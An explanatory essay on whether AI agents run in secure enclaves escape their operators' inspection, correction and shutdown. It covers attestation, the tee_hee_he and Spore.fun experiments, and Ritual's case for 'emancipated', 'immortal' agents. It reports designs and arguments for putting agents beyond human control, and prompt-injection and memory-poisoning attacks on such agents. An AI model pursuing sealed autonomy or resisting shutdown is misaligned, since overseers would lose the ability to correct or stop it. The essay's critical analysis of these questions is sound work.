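# Whether running an AI agent in a secure enclave puts it beyond its operator's oversight and shutdown

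## How enclaves work and what operator control consists of

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is a part of a computer that the hardware seals off from the rest of the machine and from the machine's owner. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk and data crossing a network, but a processor has to work on plain data, so whoever runs the machine can normally read and alter a program's memory while the program runs. Companies use enclaves to process sensitive data on rented machines without giving the owner that access.

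Some developers now run AI agents inside enclaves. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to pursue a task over many steps, acting through tools such as email accounts, web browsers and digital wallets. The enclave protects the agent from tampering and lets outsiders check which code is running. It can also shut out the operator, the person or organisation that deployed the agent and is responsible for what it does. How far the enclave shuts the operator out depends on which parts of the agent are inside it, who runs the machine, and what the operator wants to do.

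### The parts of an agent

The model takes in text and produces text. A control loop, which is ordinary code, sends the model a description of the situation, reads the reply, carries out the action given in the reply, and starts again. The agent's memory is a store of notes and documents that the loop reads between steps. Tools are functions the loop can call, such as a web search or a payment. Accounts are the agent's mailboxes, social media profiles and wallets, which it controls through passwords and cryptographic keys.

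These parts can run in different places. The AI company Nous Research helped build an agent with its own account on X. The agent's loop, memory and account credentials were inside an enclave, while the model ran outside it. The loop reached the model through OpenRouter, a service that forwards queries to AI models, and the builders acknowledged that they were trusting OpenRouter to run those queries faithfully. Operators may split an agent this way because large models need costly graphics processors, and the companies with the strongest models mostly rent out access and keep the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to themselves. An operator with a freely available model can run the model in an enclave too, since Nvidia has sold graphics processors with enclave features since 2022.

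The password to an agent's account may exist only inside the enclave, but the account is stored on the platform company's servers, and that company can suspend it. If the agent relies on a model that runs outside the enclave, the model's supplier can also change what the agent decides without changing anything inside the enclave.

### Isolation and memory encryption

Enclaves come in two main designs. The older one, Intel's SGX, protects part of a program, so the developer has to divide the application into trusted and untrusted parts. The newer design protects a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), which is then called a confidential virtual machine. The best-known versions are Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), attributes the newer design's growing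 popularity partly to the fact that developers can move an existing application into it without changing the source code.

On an ordinary server, the hypervisor (the program that creates and runs the virtual machines) can read everything inside them. Intel's 2020 white paper on TDX describes a small signed software module that runs between the hypervisor and the virtual machines. The hypervisor calls this module to create, schedule or delete a confidential virtual machine, but cannot read the machine's contents. Whenever the virtual machine pauses, the module saves the contents of the processor's registers to protected memory and clears the registers before returning control to the hypervisor.

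The processor encrypts data before sending it to main memory, using a new key for each virtual machine that no software can read. It also attaches a short integrity tag to each line of memory, so if someone corrupts the contents, the next read fails and the virtual machine terminates. The host can still access one region of memory, because network traffic and disk writes have to pass through its devices. The program inside the virtual machine must encrypt anything it sends through that region to keep it private.

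### Measurement, attestation and key release

Sealing a program in achieves little if the host loaded a doctored copy in the first place. The hardware therefore takes a measurement, a cryptographic fingerprint of the code and settings loaded at launch. The fingerprint is a hash, a short value computed so that any change to the input gives a different result. Powell (2022), in *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation*, gives AMD's rule in slightly simplified form:

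LD := Hash(LD ‖ page ‖ metadata)

LD is the running launch digest, "page" is the next block of memory that the host loads, and ‖ means joining end to end. Each round includes the previous round's result, so the final digest depends on every page and the order in which the host loads them.

The basic measurement stops at launch, and ANSSI warns that the host can add memory pages afterwards whose contents the attestation report does not reflect. The usual remedy is a chain in which the measured code checks a signature on the next piece of software before running it, and that piece checks the one after. Intel also provides extra registers in which the program can record code and data that it loads later. Confidential AI, which sells confidential computing services, found in *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* that two groups of programs on the same protected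 machine produced the same attestation although they ran different software. An agent's instructions, memories and add-on tools often arrive after launch, and an outsider learns nothing about them from the measurement unless the measured code checks or records them.

Remote attestation conveys the measurement to someone far away. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group of hardware makers, cloud providers and software developers, describes a typical exchange in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022). The checking party sends a fresh challenge to the enclave's machine, which passes it to the trusted hardware. The hardware signs the measurement and the challenge together. The checking party then verifies the signature, compares the measurement with values it already trusts, and confirms that its own challenge came back, which rules out an old report. The outsider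 who acts on the result, perhaps a customer, an auditor or a regulator, is called the relying party.

A program's image is not encrypted before launch, so the host could read any password stored in it, and secrets have to arrive after launch. Under key release, a separate service uses attestation to check an enclave's measurement and sends it a secret only if the measurement is on an approved list. Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)* describes a cloud version in which the customer sets the release policy when creating the key. Microsoft's key vault then compares the attested facts with that policy before releasing the key.

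Confidential AI gives the example of a company that licenses an expensive model to a customer. The customer receives encrypted weights, and only the approved program, started with the approved settings, can obtain the key. Similarly, a device maker can hide a model from the people who bought the device. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues list this use in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the internet engineering community's common vocabulary for attestation.

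Whoever controls the approved list has a lot of influence over an agent's future. Fixing a bug changes the program's measurement. If nobody can add the new measurement to the list, the repaired agent starts without the old version's passwords or any memory encrypted under the old keys.

### One attestation, step by step

Suppose a customer is about to give a card number to a shopping agent that runs in a confidential virtual machine on an AMD chip. The customer's software sends the agent a random challenge. Inside the enclave, the agent generates a public key, which encrypts messages, and a private key, which decrypts them. It hashes the public key together with the challenge, has the chip produce a report containing that hash, and sends back the report and the public key. The customer then makes five comparisons.

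| Part of the report | What it holds | What the customer compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Hash of the image at launch | The hash that the customer, or a trusted auditor, gets by building the published source code |
| Policy | Launch settings, including limits on debugging | The settings the customer is willing to accept |
| Report data | 64 bytes that the program fills in | A hash of the public key received and the challenge sent |
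| Security version | Version numbers of the chip's firmware | The lowest version that fixes the flaws the customer worries about |
| Signature | A signature made with a key unique to the chip | A chain of certificates ending at AMD's own root certificate |

The last two rows depend on each other. Powell explains that AMD derives the signing key from a secret in the chip combined with the firmware version numbers the chip reports. When the chip reports an update, it signs with a different key, and AMD's rules forbid it to report a newer version than the one it is running. AMD certifies the chip's key, and the customer traces the certificates from the report back to AMD.

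The signature check prevents anyone from forging a report, and the measurement check detects a genuine chip running some other program. The report data check prevents an impostor from forwarding a genuine report from someone else's enclave with the impostor's own public key, which would let the impostor read the card number. If everything matches, the customer encrypts the number with the enclave's public key and sends it.

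The attestation identifies the code but does not show that the code is any good, so an agent whose published source code makes it leak card numbers would pass every check. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026), a review that Google carried out with Intel's help, explains that Intel's certificates show that a report came from a genuine Intel platform, but customers have to judge its contents for themselves. The report also does not show who is hosting the machine. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) treats this as a serious omission, because a user who does not know whose premises the chip is on cannot judge the risk of a physical attack.

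### Operator, host, developer, relying party, hardware maker

The developer writes the agent's code, the operator deploys it, and the host runs the physical machine. The relying party checks the attestation before trusting the agent, and the hardware maker designs the chip and vouches for its keys. Birkholz and colleagues allow one entity to fill several roles in an attestation, and one entity can likewise fill several roles for an agent. A hobbyist who writes an agent and runs it on a server at home is the developer, operator and host. A company that deploys someone else's open-source agent on a rented cloud machine is only the operator.

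According to ANSSI, cloud providers that host confidential virtual machines often also supply the first code that runs inside them, and often run the key service. A customer in that position must still trust the host and loses most of the benefit of the enclave.

The Confidential Computing Consortium lists parties an enclave may have to keep out: the host's operating system, administrators, service providers, the infrastructure owner, and anyone else with physical access. The agent's operator is not obviously one of them. In AMD's scheme, the enclave serves the "guest owner", who in an ordinary deployment is the operator. The guest owner checks the attestation, supplies the secrets, and can keep a login to the virtual machine.

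An enclave shuts out its operator only if the developer also writes the software to do so. The developer leaves out remote login and has the program generate its passwords inside the enclave and never export them. Keeping the passwords there creates exclusive ownership, which means that only the code in the enclave holds the credentials for an account or wallet. The hardware then enforces these choices against everyone, including the developer.

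People worried about hardware that is secure against its own owner long before AI agents existed. In the early 2000s, large chip and software companies backed a programme called Trusted Computing, which gave each computer a key its owner could not read and let outsiders check which software the owner was running. Supporters promised fewer viruses. The free-software activist Richard Stallman called it "treacherous computing", and the Cambridge cryptographer Ross Anderson warned of the power it would give to whoever controlled the infrastructure. Some critics asked for an "owner override" that would let an owner at the keyboard make the machine attest to anything they chose. The companies refused, and supporters argued that nobody else could rely on an attestation the owner can forge. A backdoor into an agent's enclave would raise the same objection.

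### The five powers

An operator may want to do five different things to an agent, and an enclave affects each differently.

The first part of operator control is watching the agent's actions, including the messages it sends, the payments it makes and the tools it calls. Memory encryption does not hide a public post or a transfer on a public blockchain, but it can hide a private message sent over an encrypted connection, unless the agent's code also writes a log that the operator can read.

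Enclaves exist to prevent inspection of the agent's internal state, which consists of its memory, its instructions and the intermediate steps of its work. An operator can still keep the ability to inspect these by arranging for it in advance. Intel's design allows debugging if someone authorises it when the virtual machine is created, and anyone who checks the attestation can see that setting.

Changing the agent's code includes repairing it as well as giving it new instructions. Nobody outside a working enclave can edit the program inside it. The operator can start a new version, but the key-release rule determines whether that version can access the old one's secrets.

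Stopping the agent means ending the program and keeping it from starting again. Taking back its accounts and money means recovering the passwords and wallet keys, or getting the platforms to reassign the accounts.

An operator can have some of these powers and lack others, so a claim that an agent is out of its operator's control may be true of its wallet even if the operator can still shut it down. If the wallet key exists only in the enclave's memory, an operator without a copy can stop the agent by switching off the machine, but this leaves its money inaccessible because the key disappears when the virtual machine ends. An operator who still controls the recovery address for the agent's email can take back the mailbox without access to the machine.

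### What manufacturers do and do not promise

The Confidential Computing Consortium defines an enclave as an environment where unauthorised parties cannot view or alter data in use, or alter the code. The Consortium offers only "a level of assurance" of this, and it excludes sophisticated physical attacks. ANSSI says people have regularly circumvented these protections in the ten years since they appeared.

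None of the three properties guarantees that the program will keep running. The Consortium considers attacks on availability outside the scope of current enclaves. Intel states that protecting a virtual machine against denial of service by the hypervisor "is not a security objective" of TDX, and Swidowski and colleagues explain that this is because the host can withhold the resources the virtual machine needs. In 2021 slides on SEV-SNP, AMD likewise left resource allocation and scheduling to the hypervisor. In *Confidential Computing*, Bertani and colleagues compared Intel's and AMD's systems with Arm's CCA and IBM's PEF, and listed denial of service against the protected machine as out of scope for all four.

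The omission suits cloud providers, which have to be able to reclaim memory and processor time from customers who stop paying. Intel's design doesn't let the virtual machine deny service to the hypervisor. Reshetova and Bilbao write in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* that the Linux kernel assumes the host can create, pause and destroy the virtual machine, and can cut off its processor time, memory or network bandwidth at any time.

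The host can therefore still shut the enclave down. An operator who owns the server can cut its power. One who rents it can delete the virtual machine through a customer account or ask the cloud provider to do so. If a third party rents the machine, the operator can't shut it down directly and has to persuade someone who can.

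## The case for agents their makers cannot touch

Some developers want to give up most of these powers and use an enclave to do it. They argue that people who follow an ordinary agent online or trust it with money cannot tell its acts from its developer's. The developer knows the password to the agent's social media account and has a copy of its wallet key, and so can post, trade or delete things as the agent. In the post announcing their enclave agent, Nous Research and its partners gave the example of Truth Terminal, an AI persona on X whose replies a person had to copy across by hand. They acknowledged that this person might be relaying the model's words faithfully, but said followers had no way to check.

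A developer's promise not to interfere doesn't help much, because nobody can deliberately forget a password. The builders compared this to a puppet show. As long as the strings exist, the audience can't confirm that the puppeteer is keeping a promise to let the puppet move freely. On this view, an arrangement is convincing only if the developer never has the password and strangers can verify this.

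The builders partly wanted the spectacle of an agent running with no one able to rescue it. The risk of theft is a stronger argument. Phala, which supplied the software that ran the agent's virtual machine, warned that a server's owner can "rug" an ordinary agent, which is cryptocurrency slang for making off with other people's funds. Ritual Foundation's *Smart Agents* reports that people frequently controlled the wallets of supposedly autonomous agents, and that most agents exposed their private keys to developers. Both organisations promote enclave platforms, so they have an interest in finding this problem.

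Moltbook, a social network meant only for AI agents, provided some independent evidence in early 2026. Gal Nagli of the security company Wiz obtained credentials that would have let him pose as any agent on the site, and Fortune (2026) reported his conclusion that nobody could verify whether an agent or a person had written a post. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) qualifies that conclusion. It classified accounts by how regularly they posted, on the theory that unattended agents post more regularly than people do. After an outage forced operators to log their agents in again, 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular patterns, against 36.9% overall, as one would expect if people were directing those accounts by hand. Outsiders can therefore learn something about who runs a large group of accounts, but they still can't establish who wrote a particular post or moved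 a particular payment, which is the assurance the enclave builders want.

### The tee_hee_he experiment

On 29 October 2024, members of Nous Research and Teleport/Flashbots, a group from the Ethereum cryptocurrency world, released an agent on X under the name tee_hee_he. They gave the enclave, an Intel TDX virtual machine, exclusive ownership of the X account, its email account and an Ethereum wallet. The program generated the passwords and the wallet key inside the enclave, and no person saw them. The agent posted every thirty minutes and could send and receive ether, Ethereum's currency.

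Nous Research and its partners distinguished the agent's "body" from its "property". The body was its memory, control loop and model, which could be public as long as nobody could tamper with them. The property was its accounts, which also had to be secret, since anyone who reads a password can use it. Preventing interference therefore gives no reason to hide the agent's thoughts from its operator. Followers would still have proof that no human was posting as the agent if the operator could read its thoughts but not change them.

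The attestation was meant to convince a stranger that a genuine Intel chip was running the published program, that the operating system had no remote login, and that the program already had sole control of the account. To establish the last point, the published code first took control of the account and only then put the account's username into the part of the attestation that the program fills in itself. Someone who trusted Intel's hardware could read the code, compare the measurements, and conclude that no human could post as tee_hee_he.

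Few followers could have carried out that check. Phala acknowledged that outsiders could not yet rebuild the operating system image exactly from its source code, though they could download the image and inspect it. The file that specified the program also contained access keys for outside services, so the builders couldn't publish it in full. Phala instead used a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique for proving a statement without revealing the data behind it, to show that the file named the right program. Nous Research's post still had "TODO" in several places where links to the evidence belonged, although Phala published a link to the attestation.

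A bigger gap was that the model ran outside the enclave, and the agent reached it through OpenRouter. The builders' own standard required every component to be credibly free of human interference. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, advises softening any claim about a whole agent's integrity when the enclave covers only some of its parts. The attestation could show that nobody had edited a reply after it entered the enclave, but not which model had written the reply or whether someone had changed it on the way. People had also supplied the access keys, so whoever held the accounts behind those keys could presumably have cut the agent off from its model.

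The builders disclosed the other limits. Seven days after launch, the program would print the account credentials in a log so that a human could recover the account or pass it to another agent. An administrator could not inspect or influence the virtual machine "except by stopping the VM entirely". The agent also ran on a single machine, which the builders could unplug. For that week, they could not inspect the agent, change it or take back its accounts, but they could still stop it, and anyone could watch its public posts.

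Thirty-four minutes after the announcement, somebody launched a cryptocurrency token called $TEE. According to ChainCatcher's *The counterattack of ETH AI Meme* (2024), its market value approached $50 million within six hours and then fell back to $20 million. The builders disowned the token. Phala went further, saying that the attestation data made it easy to verify that the agent and the token were not linked. This overstated what the data could show. A buyer could read the attested code and confirm that the program did not issue the token, but an attestation does not record what the people around an agent have bought, sold or arranged among themselves.

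### Ritual's seven properties

tee_hee_he was a free experiment that its makers nicknamed a pet rock. Ritual, a company that runs a blockchain for AI agents, has made a business of the same idea. Ritual's *Vision* looks forward to agents that keep what they earn and carry on "after the original human operator closes the laptop". It argues that the leading AI labs will not build such agents, because they have promised the public guardrails and kill switches and still make their money with people in the loop.

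Ritual explains its thesis in essays on its website, two of which bear on enclaves. *Artificial Intelligence* defines autonomy through seven properties, and *TEEs as the Execution Layer of Autonomous Intelligence* explains what an enclave contributes to each.

| Property | What Ritual means by it | What an enclave adds, according to Ritual | What else the agent needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | The agent survives crashes and the loss of any one server | An identity that can resume on another machine | A network that restarts the agent and keeps its memory |
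| Emancipation | Nobody can force it into actions it did not choose, or seize its keys unilaterally | Keys that the program creates and uses with no human custodian | Rules on which programs may act, and safeguards against a break-in |
| Teleportability | Its identity and memory can move between machines | A check that the same agent has arrived | Lasting storage and a recoverable identity |
| Financial sovereignty | It holds assets and signs its own payments | Signing rights tied to an approved program | Wallet software and auditable spending rules |
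| Privacy | It thinks in private and acts in public | Concealment of prompts, secrets and unfinished work | Rules for keys, and secure channels in and out |
| Internet-native interoperability | It can use the websites and services people use | Protected logins, and actions traceable to attested code | Access controls and a connection to each service |
| Computational sovereignty | It has lasting access to a model that nobody can withdraw | A way to run an open model on rented machines more privately | Affordable computing and suitable models |

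Ritual asks for more secrecy than the tee_hee_he builders, who were content for an agent's thinking to be public. Ritual holds that an agent has no meaningful autonomy if it is "perfectly predictable and controllable", and that people who can read its reasoning may censor, profile or influence it. On this view, an operator should lose the power to inspect the agent as well as to alter it. This much larger demand needs its own defence, because proving that nobody has impersonated an agent doesn't require hiding its reasoning.

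tee_hee_he would also fail the test of computational sovereignty. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, made the same complaint about another project in February 2026. A developer using the name Sigil had described an agent that could earn money, improve itself and make copies of itself, as ForkLog reported. Buterin objected, among other things, that the agent relied on OpenAI and Anthropic. According to CryptoRank, he considered this enough to make the label "self-sovereign" inaccurate.

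Ritual's enclave essay is more qualified than its title suggests. Ritual acknowledges that attackers have broken enclaves through side channels, which are indirect traces of a computation such as its timing, and that the whole approach depends on trusting the chip makers. So it recommends changing keys regularly, limiting the damage one broken enclave can do, and staying able to revoke approved programs, because "a measured system that cannot be deprecated is not a secure system".

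That last caveat is in tension with emancipation, because if a network can revoke an agent's program, people outside the enclave can cut the agent off from its keys. But the definition of emancipation rules out only unilateral seizure, and Ritual says that enclaves change "the locus of control" without abolishing governance. The agent would be free of any single owner but still subject to whoever maintains the list of approved programs. Ritual wants to distribute that authority across a shared network. The essay doesn't explain who would decide to revoke a misbehaving agent, or whether the person who deployed it would have any special say.

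Ritual sells the infrastructure it recommends. Developers pay for every deployment in the company's own token, RITUAL, and an agent that can pay its own bills indefinitely is a permanent customer. The marketing goes further than the thesis. The Ritual Foundation advertises "Immortality as a protocol guarantee", while Ritual's website says that an agent keeps running only as long as its wallet can cover the cost. Phala similarly offers agents that it describes as sealed from everyone, including their creators.

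### From "no human can interfere" to "the agent is autonomous"

Ritual says it uses "autonomy" literally, for a system that can keep operating without a human in the loop or a platform that holds its keys. That makes a well-sealed agent autonomous more or less by definition. But the advocates go on to use the word for acting on one's own judgement. Ritual writes of actions the agent "did not choose", and the tee_hee_he post ends with a passage about AIs as subjects that decide according to their own values. Whether a program acts on its own judgement depends on where its decisions come from, not on whether a human can reach into it while it runs.

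Suppose the developers had replaced tee_hee_he's language model with a list of their own jokes, posted one every half hour. The enclave would still be the account's sole owner, the attestation would still be valid, and nobody could interfere, but every word would be the developers'. Now suppose an agent's operator keeps a spare password and never uses it. The agent decides exactly as it would if the password did not exist, although outsiders can't be sure that the password was never used.

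Real agents fall somewhere between these cases. *When Agents Talk* (2026) examined Moltbook and found that agents there worked from files in which people had set out the agents' beliefs, personality and posting rules. Some operators probably gave detailed directions, while others left a lot open. A passage from MIT Technology Review, quoted in Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026), described even the posts that bots wrote as "more puppetry than autonomy". If such an agent were put in an enclave, its owner could no longer change its instructions, but they would still be the owner's instructions.

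Ritual partly concedes this when it discusses how agents should work alone for long periods. It suggests that people interact with an agent intensively at the start, so that it learns their objective before they leave it to work alone. The agent's purpose then comes from a human, and the enclave protects the agent while it carries out that purpose.

People can also steer a sealed agent without having its keys. *When Agents Talk* describes campaigns on Moltbook in which people planted instructions in posts for agents to read and follow, a technique called prompt injection. An enclave protects the program's memory, but it doesn't stop misleading messages from influencing what the program does. Such a message could lead an agent to pay a stranger even though the agent alone controls its wallet.

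Sealing an agent also doesn't settle how much it may decide alone. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design choice, separate from the agent's operating environment, and ranks agents by the role left to the user, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. tee_hee_he left everyone in the role of observer. A developer could instead seal in a rule that the agent must wait for a person's approval before each payment, and the enclave would protect that rule just as firmly.

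The non-interference argument doesn't need the word "autonomous". Someone who deposits money with a trading agent needs to know that the developer can't take it, and has little reason to care whether the agent has values of its own. The builders' opening claim, that no human would control the system after setting it up, was about as narrow. An attestation could support that claim if the model runs inside the enclave and the hardware is intact.

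Other researchers define independence without requiring that an agent have exclusive control of its keys. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in its title for AI systems that can pay for and extend their own operation without human involvement. An agent could meet that definition even if its developer kept a copy of its wallet key. It could also have exclusive control of its wallet but not meet the definition because it ran out of money.

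Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, tried to prove which decision-maker is acting by means of cryptography instead of an enclave. The agent is a tiny neural network whose 416 weights follow from its private key:

W = HKDF(sk, tag)

Here sk is the private key, tag is a fixed label, and HKDF is a standard function that expands a key into a longer string of random-looking numbers. The agent publishes a fingerprint of W at the start, and a blockchain checks every later step against it. In tests the chain rejected a substituted network, and the agent ran for 2.36 days, during which its host restarted it twice. This check ties each action to a particular network more directly than tee_hee_he's attestation did, because that attestation didn't cover the agent's model. But the weights are effectively random and never change, so the network has learned nothing, and proving which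 network acted doesn't show that it used judgement. Suzuki also notes that an operator who hosts the agent on a single machine can still halt or seize it.

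## The case that such agents leave nobody in control

Critics argue that a seal meant to keep out a dishonest operator also keeps out an honest one who is trying to correct a fault, and that faults are likely because AI models are unreliable. Models make up facts, misjudge situations and follow instructions from people with no authority over them. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) explains why it is hard to prevent models from following unauthorized instructions. An operating system can mark an area of memory as data and refuse to run anything stored there. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and can't reliably separate them, so it may treat a sentence on a web page as a command. Researchers have built filters against such commands, but no fix is in wide use.

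Prompt injection exploits this confusion of instructions and data, and an enclave is no defence against it, as with the planted posts on Moltbook. *When Agents Handle Secrets* does not claim that confidential computing prevents such attacks, or that it stops harmful content from a sender who has passed an identity check. Many of these agents also use blockchains to make payments, and *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) warns that a blockchain doesn't solve prompt injection either. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes a manipulated agent as a "hijacked authorized agent", whose credentials remain valid while it works for an attacker.

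In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) showed that an enclave can protect a program without making it reliable. They ran a guardrail, a filter that checks an agent's inputs and answers, inside an enclave so that users could verify that it had run as published. Verification caught all 210 of their attempts to tamper with the guardrail's code, the attestation or the agent's answer. But the content-safety guardrail they tested, itself an AI model, recognised only 54% of the unsafe examples in the test data.

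Suppose someone persuades a trading agent that a worthless token is valuable. The operator of an ordinary agent could open its memory, delete the false entry, tighten the filter and, if necessary, move the money out with a spare key. The operator of a fully sealed agent can do none of this, so any proof a developer gives that nobody can interfere with the agent is also proof that nobody can repair it. The hardware blocks access to the memory even when the operator wants to fix a fault. The key-release rule may also keep a repaired version from getting the old version's wallet key.

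This reasoning is sound for three of an operator's five powers: inspecting the agent, changing its code and taking back its money. It doesn't apply to stopping the agent, because enclave makers never promised that a program would keep running. To conclude that nobody is in control, critics also have to show that nobody can stop the program, or that the people who can stop it won't.

### What builders told Hu, Liu and Rong

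The fullest evidence on how builders see the problem comes from *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025), a study of agents that run on blockchains or in enclaves and hold their own keys. The revised version draws on 13 interviews of 60 to 90 minutes each, up from eight interviews in the first version, and on ten public recordings of talks and panel discussions. The researchers emailed known developers of such agents, then asked interviewees to suggest others. Participants included developers at decentralised cloud companies, a games developer, the creator of a social app and an academic. One researcher sorted the transcripts into themes, and the others reviewed the results.

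Trust was the main reason people gave for building these agents. One interviewee said investors trust an agent with its own keys because no human can "dump" its holdings (sell them suddenly at everyone else's expense). Another said that AIs "are not going to trick people like humans do". Interviewees also described agents voting and paying out grants on behalf of online collectives, with followers watching every payment on a blockchain. Some worried that an agent with a wallet and an audience can quickly mobilise people and money.

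The problems they reported were mostly about what happens when an agent misbehaves. Nobody can punish an agent, it's unclear who is liable for it, strangers can plant false memories in it, and its makers may be unable to intervene. Many builders had not fully foreseen these problems before deployment. Hu and colleagues find it paradoxical that builders remove the need to trust a human operator but make everyone trust a language model known to be unreliable. Their table comparing these agents with conventional ones includes the following rows.

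| Feature | Centralised agents | Decentralised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Control or ownership | A central entity | The agent itself, or an online collective |
| Accountability | Human owner | Diffused |
| Resistant to planted memories | No | No |
| Kill switch | Yes | "No by Default" |
| Governance | Policy and law enforcement | Protocol, meaning rules built into the infrastructure |

The qualifier "by default" is needed because a developer can choose to include a way to stop the agent. One interviewee, a developer at a decentralised cloud company, said that "it's very difficult to have a kill-switch inside a TEE" unless someone designs it in from the start. This is plausible for a switch inside the enclave, since nobody outside can edit the running program, but the remark doesn't cover cutting the power from outside.

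The same developer noted that it's hard to prove an agent has shut down for good. Attestation is little help, because it can't rule out that a copy is running elsewhere or that someone has kept what they need to restart the agent. If a regulator orders an operator to shut down an agent, the operator might therefore comply fully and still be unable to prove it.

Someone who can stop an agent can't necessarily post in its name or spend its money, so Hu and colleagues are too quick to argue that a kill switch defeats the purpose of such an agent by leaving a human in central control. The builders of tee_hee_he could have unplugged their machine at any time during the agent's week of independence, and this did not weaken their evidence that no human could post from its account. A kill switch does give its holder some leverage, since halting a trading agent at the wrong moment could cost its depositors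 money. But depositors mainly fear theft, which an off switch alone doesn't allow.

Several interviewees also doubted that today's agents are hard to stop. Three said people can deactivate an agent by withdrawing the services it depends on. The games developer thought an agent whose logic was entirely on a blockchain would be hard to stop without pausing the whole network, but said most current agents stop working when someone cuts off their data feeds or their access to outside services such as the model. Another interviewee said the agent as a whole isn't really decentralised, because the models are not on a blockchain and the agents mostly act on centralised platforms.

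These interviews are good evidence of what some builders believe and did, but weak evidence on whether anyone can stop a sealed agent, because nobody in the study tried. The group was small, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that recruiting through referrals tends to bring in people with similar backgrounds. One scripted question, about what would happen if something went wrong "and you can't stop it", also assumed the point in dispute. Hu and colleagues write that a deployer cannot shut down such an agent, but they are describing what the design is meant to achieve, and some of their interviewees disagreed that current agents achieve it.

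### Spore.fun

One interviewee had helped build Spore.fun, an experiment in which AI agents competed to survive and reproduce. Marvin Tong and the team at Phala launched it on 25 December 2024. Phala's software had also run tee_hee_he's virtual machine. Each agent ran in a Phala enclave, issued its own cryptocurrency token, promoted it on X and used the proceeds to pay for its computing. If the token's total value reached $500,000, the agent could create offspring with slightly altered settings. If the token didn't reach that value in time, an automatic rule shut the agent down. Phala advertised the project as evolution "without human intervention".

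In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) studied the experiment using 17,214 posts by the original agent, blockchain records and two interviews with the developers. The agents produced 13 offspring, the last of them in a fifth generation. By 18 May 2025 only the original agent was still alive, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

The developer told Hu and colleagues that outsiders had flooded one agent's feed with messages about "Betty's token" until the agent believed that it owned the token. The agents were open to this because they stored every mention and reply they received on X and drew on these memories when writing new posts. In a similar episode, internet trolls repeated an insult until an agent began using it. The same developer had called running an agent in an enclave "the only cure" for the fear that someone might hijack it. An enclave may keep people from breaking into the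 program, but it protected the false memory along with everything else, and these outsiders influenced the agents just by sending them messages.

The damage seems to have been slight, as neither account mentions stolen money. The incident shows that strangers can mislead a sealed agent. Neither account describes an attempt to correct the agent's belief, so the incident doesn't show that the makers couldn't have done so.

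Memory also affected the agents in unplanned ways. Two of the offspring, Adam and Eve, started from identical code, but after two weeks of separate conversations on X, Adam posted that he wanted no human involvement in the design of his descendants, while Eve welcomed it. Hu and Rong attribute this to different memories and the randomness of language models, not to any real intention. An attestation covering only the shared code would have been identical for both, so nobody could have used it to predict which agent would reject human involvement.

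People still had a good deal of control over Spore.fun. When automated traders ruined early launches by buying new tokens the moment they appeared, the developers rewrote the launch procedure, and later rewrote it again. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (Chaffer, Cotlage and Goldston, 2025) reported that holders of an agent's token voted on the characteristics and purpose of its offspring. X limited accounts to 2,400 posts a day and could suspend any bot it considered manipulative. According to Hu and Rong, the developers also had a kill switch that could end any agent "at will".

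Hu and Rong later contradicted their earlier account in *Sovereign Agents* (2026), writing that even the original developers cannot terminate a Spore.fun agent after deployment. In *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (2026), they repeated this claim and added that the deployers cannot inspect the agents or seize their funds, citing the 2025 case study as their source on the project. The developers may have given up the switch in the meantime, but neither paper reports this. The earlier account is more credible on termination because it drew on interviews with the people who ran the experiment. The claims about inspection and funds fit better with how enclaves work. Spore.fun is therefore a reasonable example of agents whose makers can't read their memory or take their money, but it is weak evidence that the makers can't shut them down.

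### Why ordinary law may fail

Hu, Rong and Janna Tay give four reasons why the law may be unable to deal with such agents. The agents operate on networks that cross borders, so no single country's law fully applies. Their design resists outside control. Authorities may be able to identify and punish the people who launched an agent but not stop the agent itself. And an agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it, charge it with a crime or hold it liable. *Is Decentralized Artificial Intelligence Governable?* (Hu, 2025) summarises their earlier paper and compares the resilience of these systems to that of a spreading virus.

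An enclave alone doesn't create all of these difficulties. The chip is physically located in some country, and a court there could order the host to switch the machine off if someone can find it. An agent that could copy itself to other hosts would be harder to locate. Ordinary programs also lack legal personhood, and courts look to the people who own or use them instead. An agent's lack of personhood becomes a serious problem only if no such person can be found, or if that person can't do anything about the agent.

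In *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, Hu and Rong call these two situations an "accountability gap", where nobody can identify a person to hold responsible, and an "incapacitation gap", where the authorities know who is responsible but that person cannot change or stop the system. Their example of an incapacitation gap is Tornado Cash, a service on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes users' funds to hide where payments come from. In 2024 a court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison for money laundering, but the service kept running.

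The comparison with an enclave agent is weak in one important respect. Tornado Cash kept running because thousands of independent computers execute its code on Ethereum, whereas a typical enclave program runs on one machine, which its host can switch off. Sanctions also sharply reduced the use of Tornado Cash, as Hu and Rong acknowledge, because the businesses that connected people to it complied. Agents that depend on a model supplier, a social network and a cloud provider are exposed to the same kind of pressure.

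In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong argue that responsibility can also disappear because many parties each supply part of the system. The network company carries data without examining it, the computers that maintain the blockchain process any valid transaction, the host can't see inside the enclave, and the chip maker has designed the chip so that even the maker can't look in. Each can reasonably say that the agent's conduct is someone else's responsibility. This reasonably explains why nobody might notice a problem, but it's less convincing as a reason why nobody could act on one, since a host who can't see what a program is doing can still end it after a complaint.

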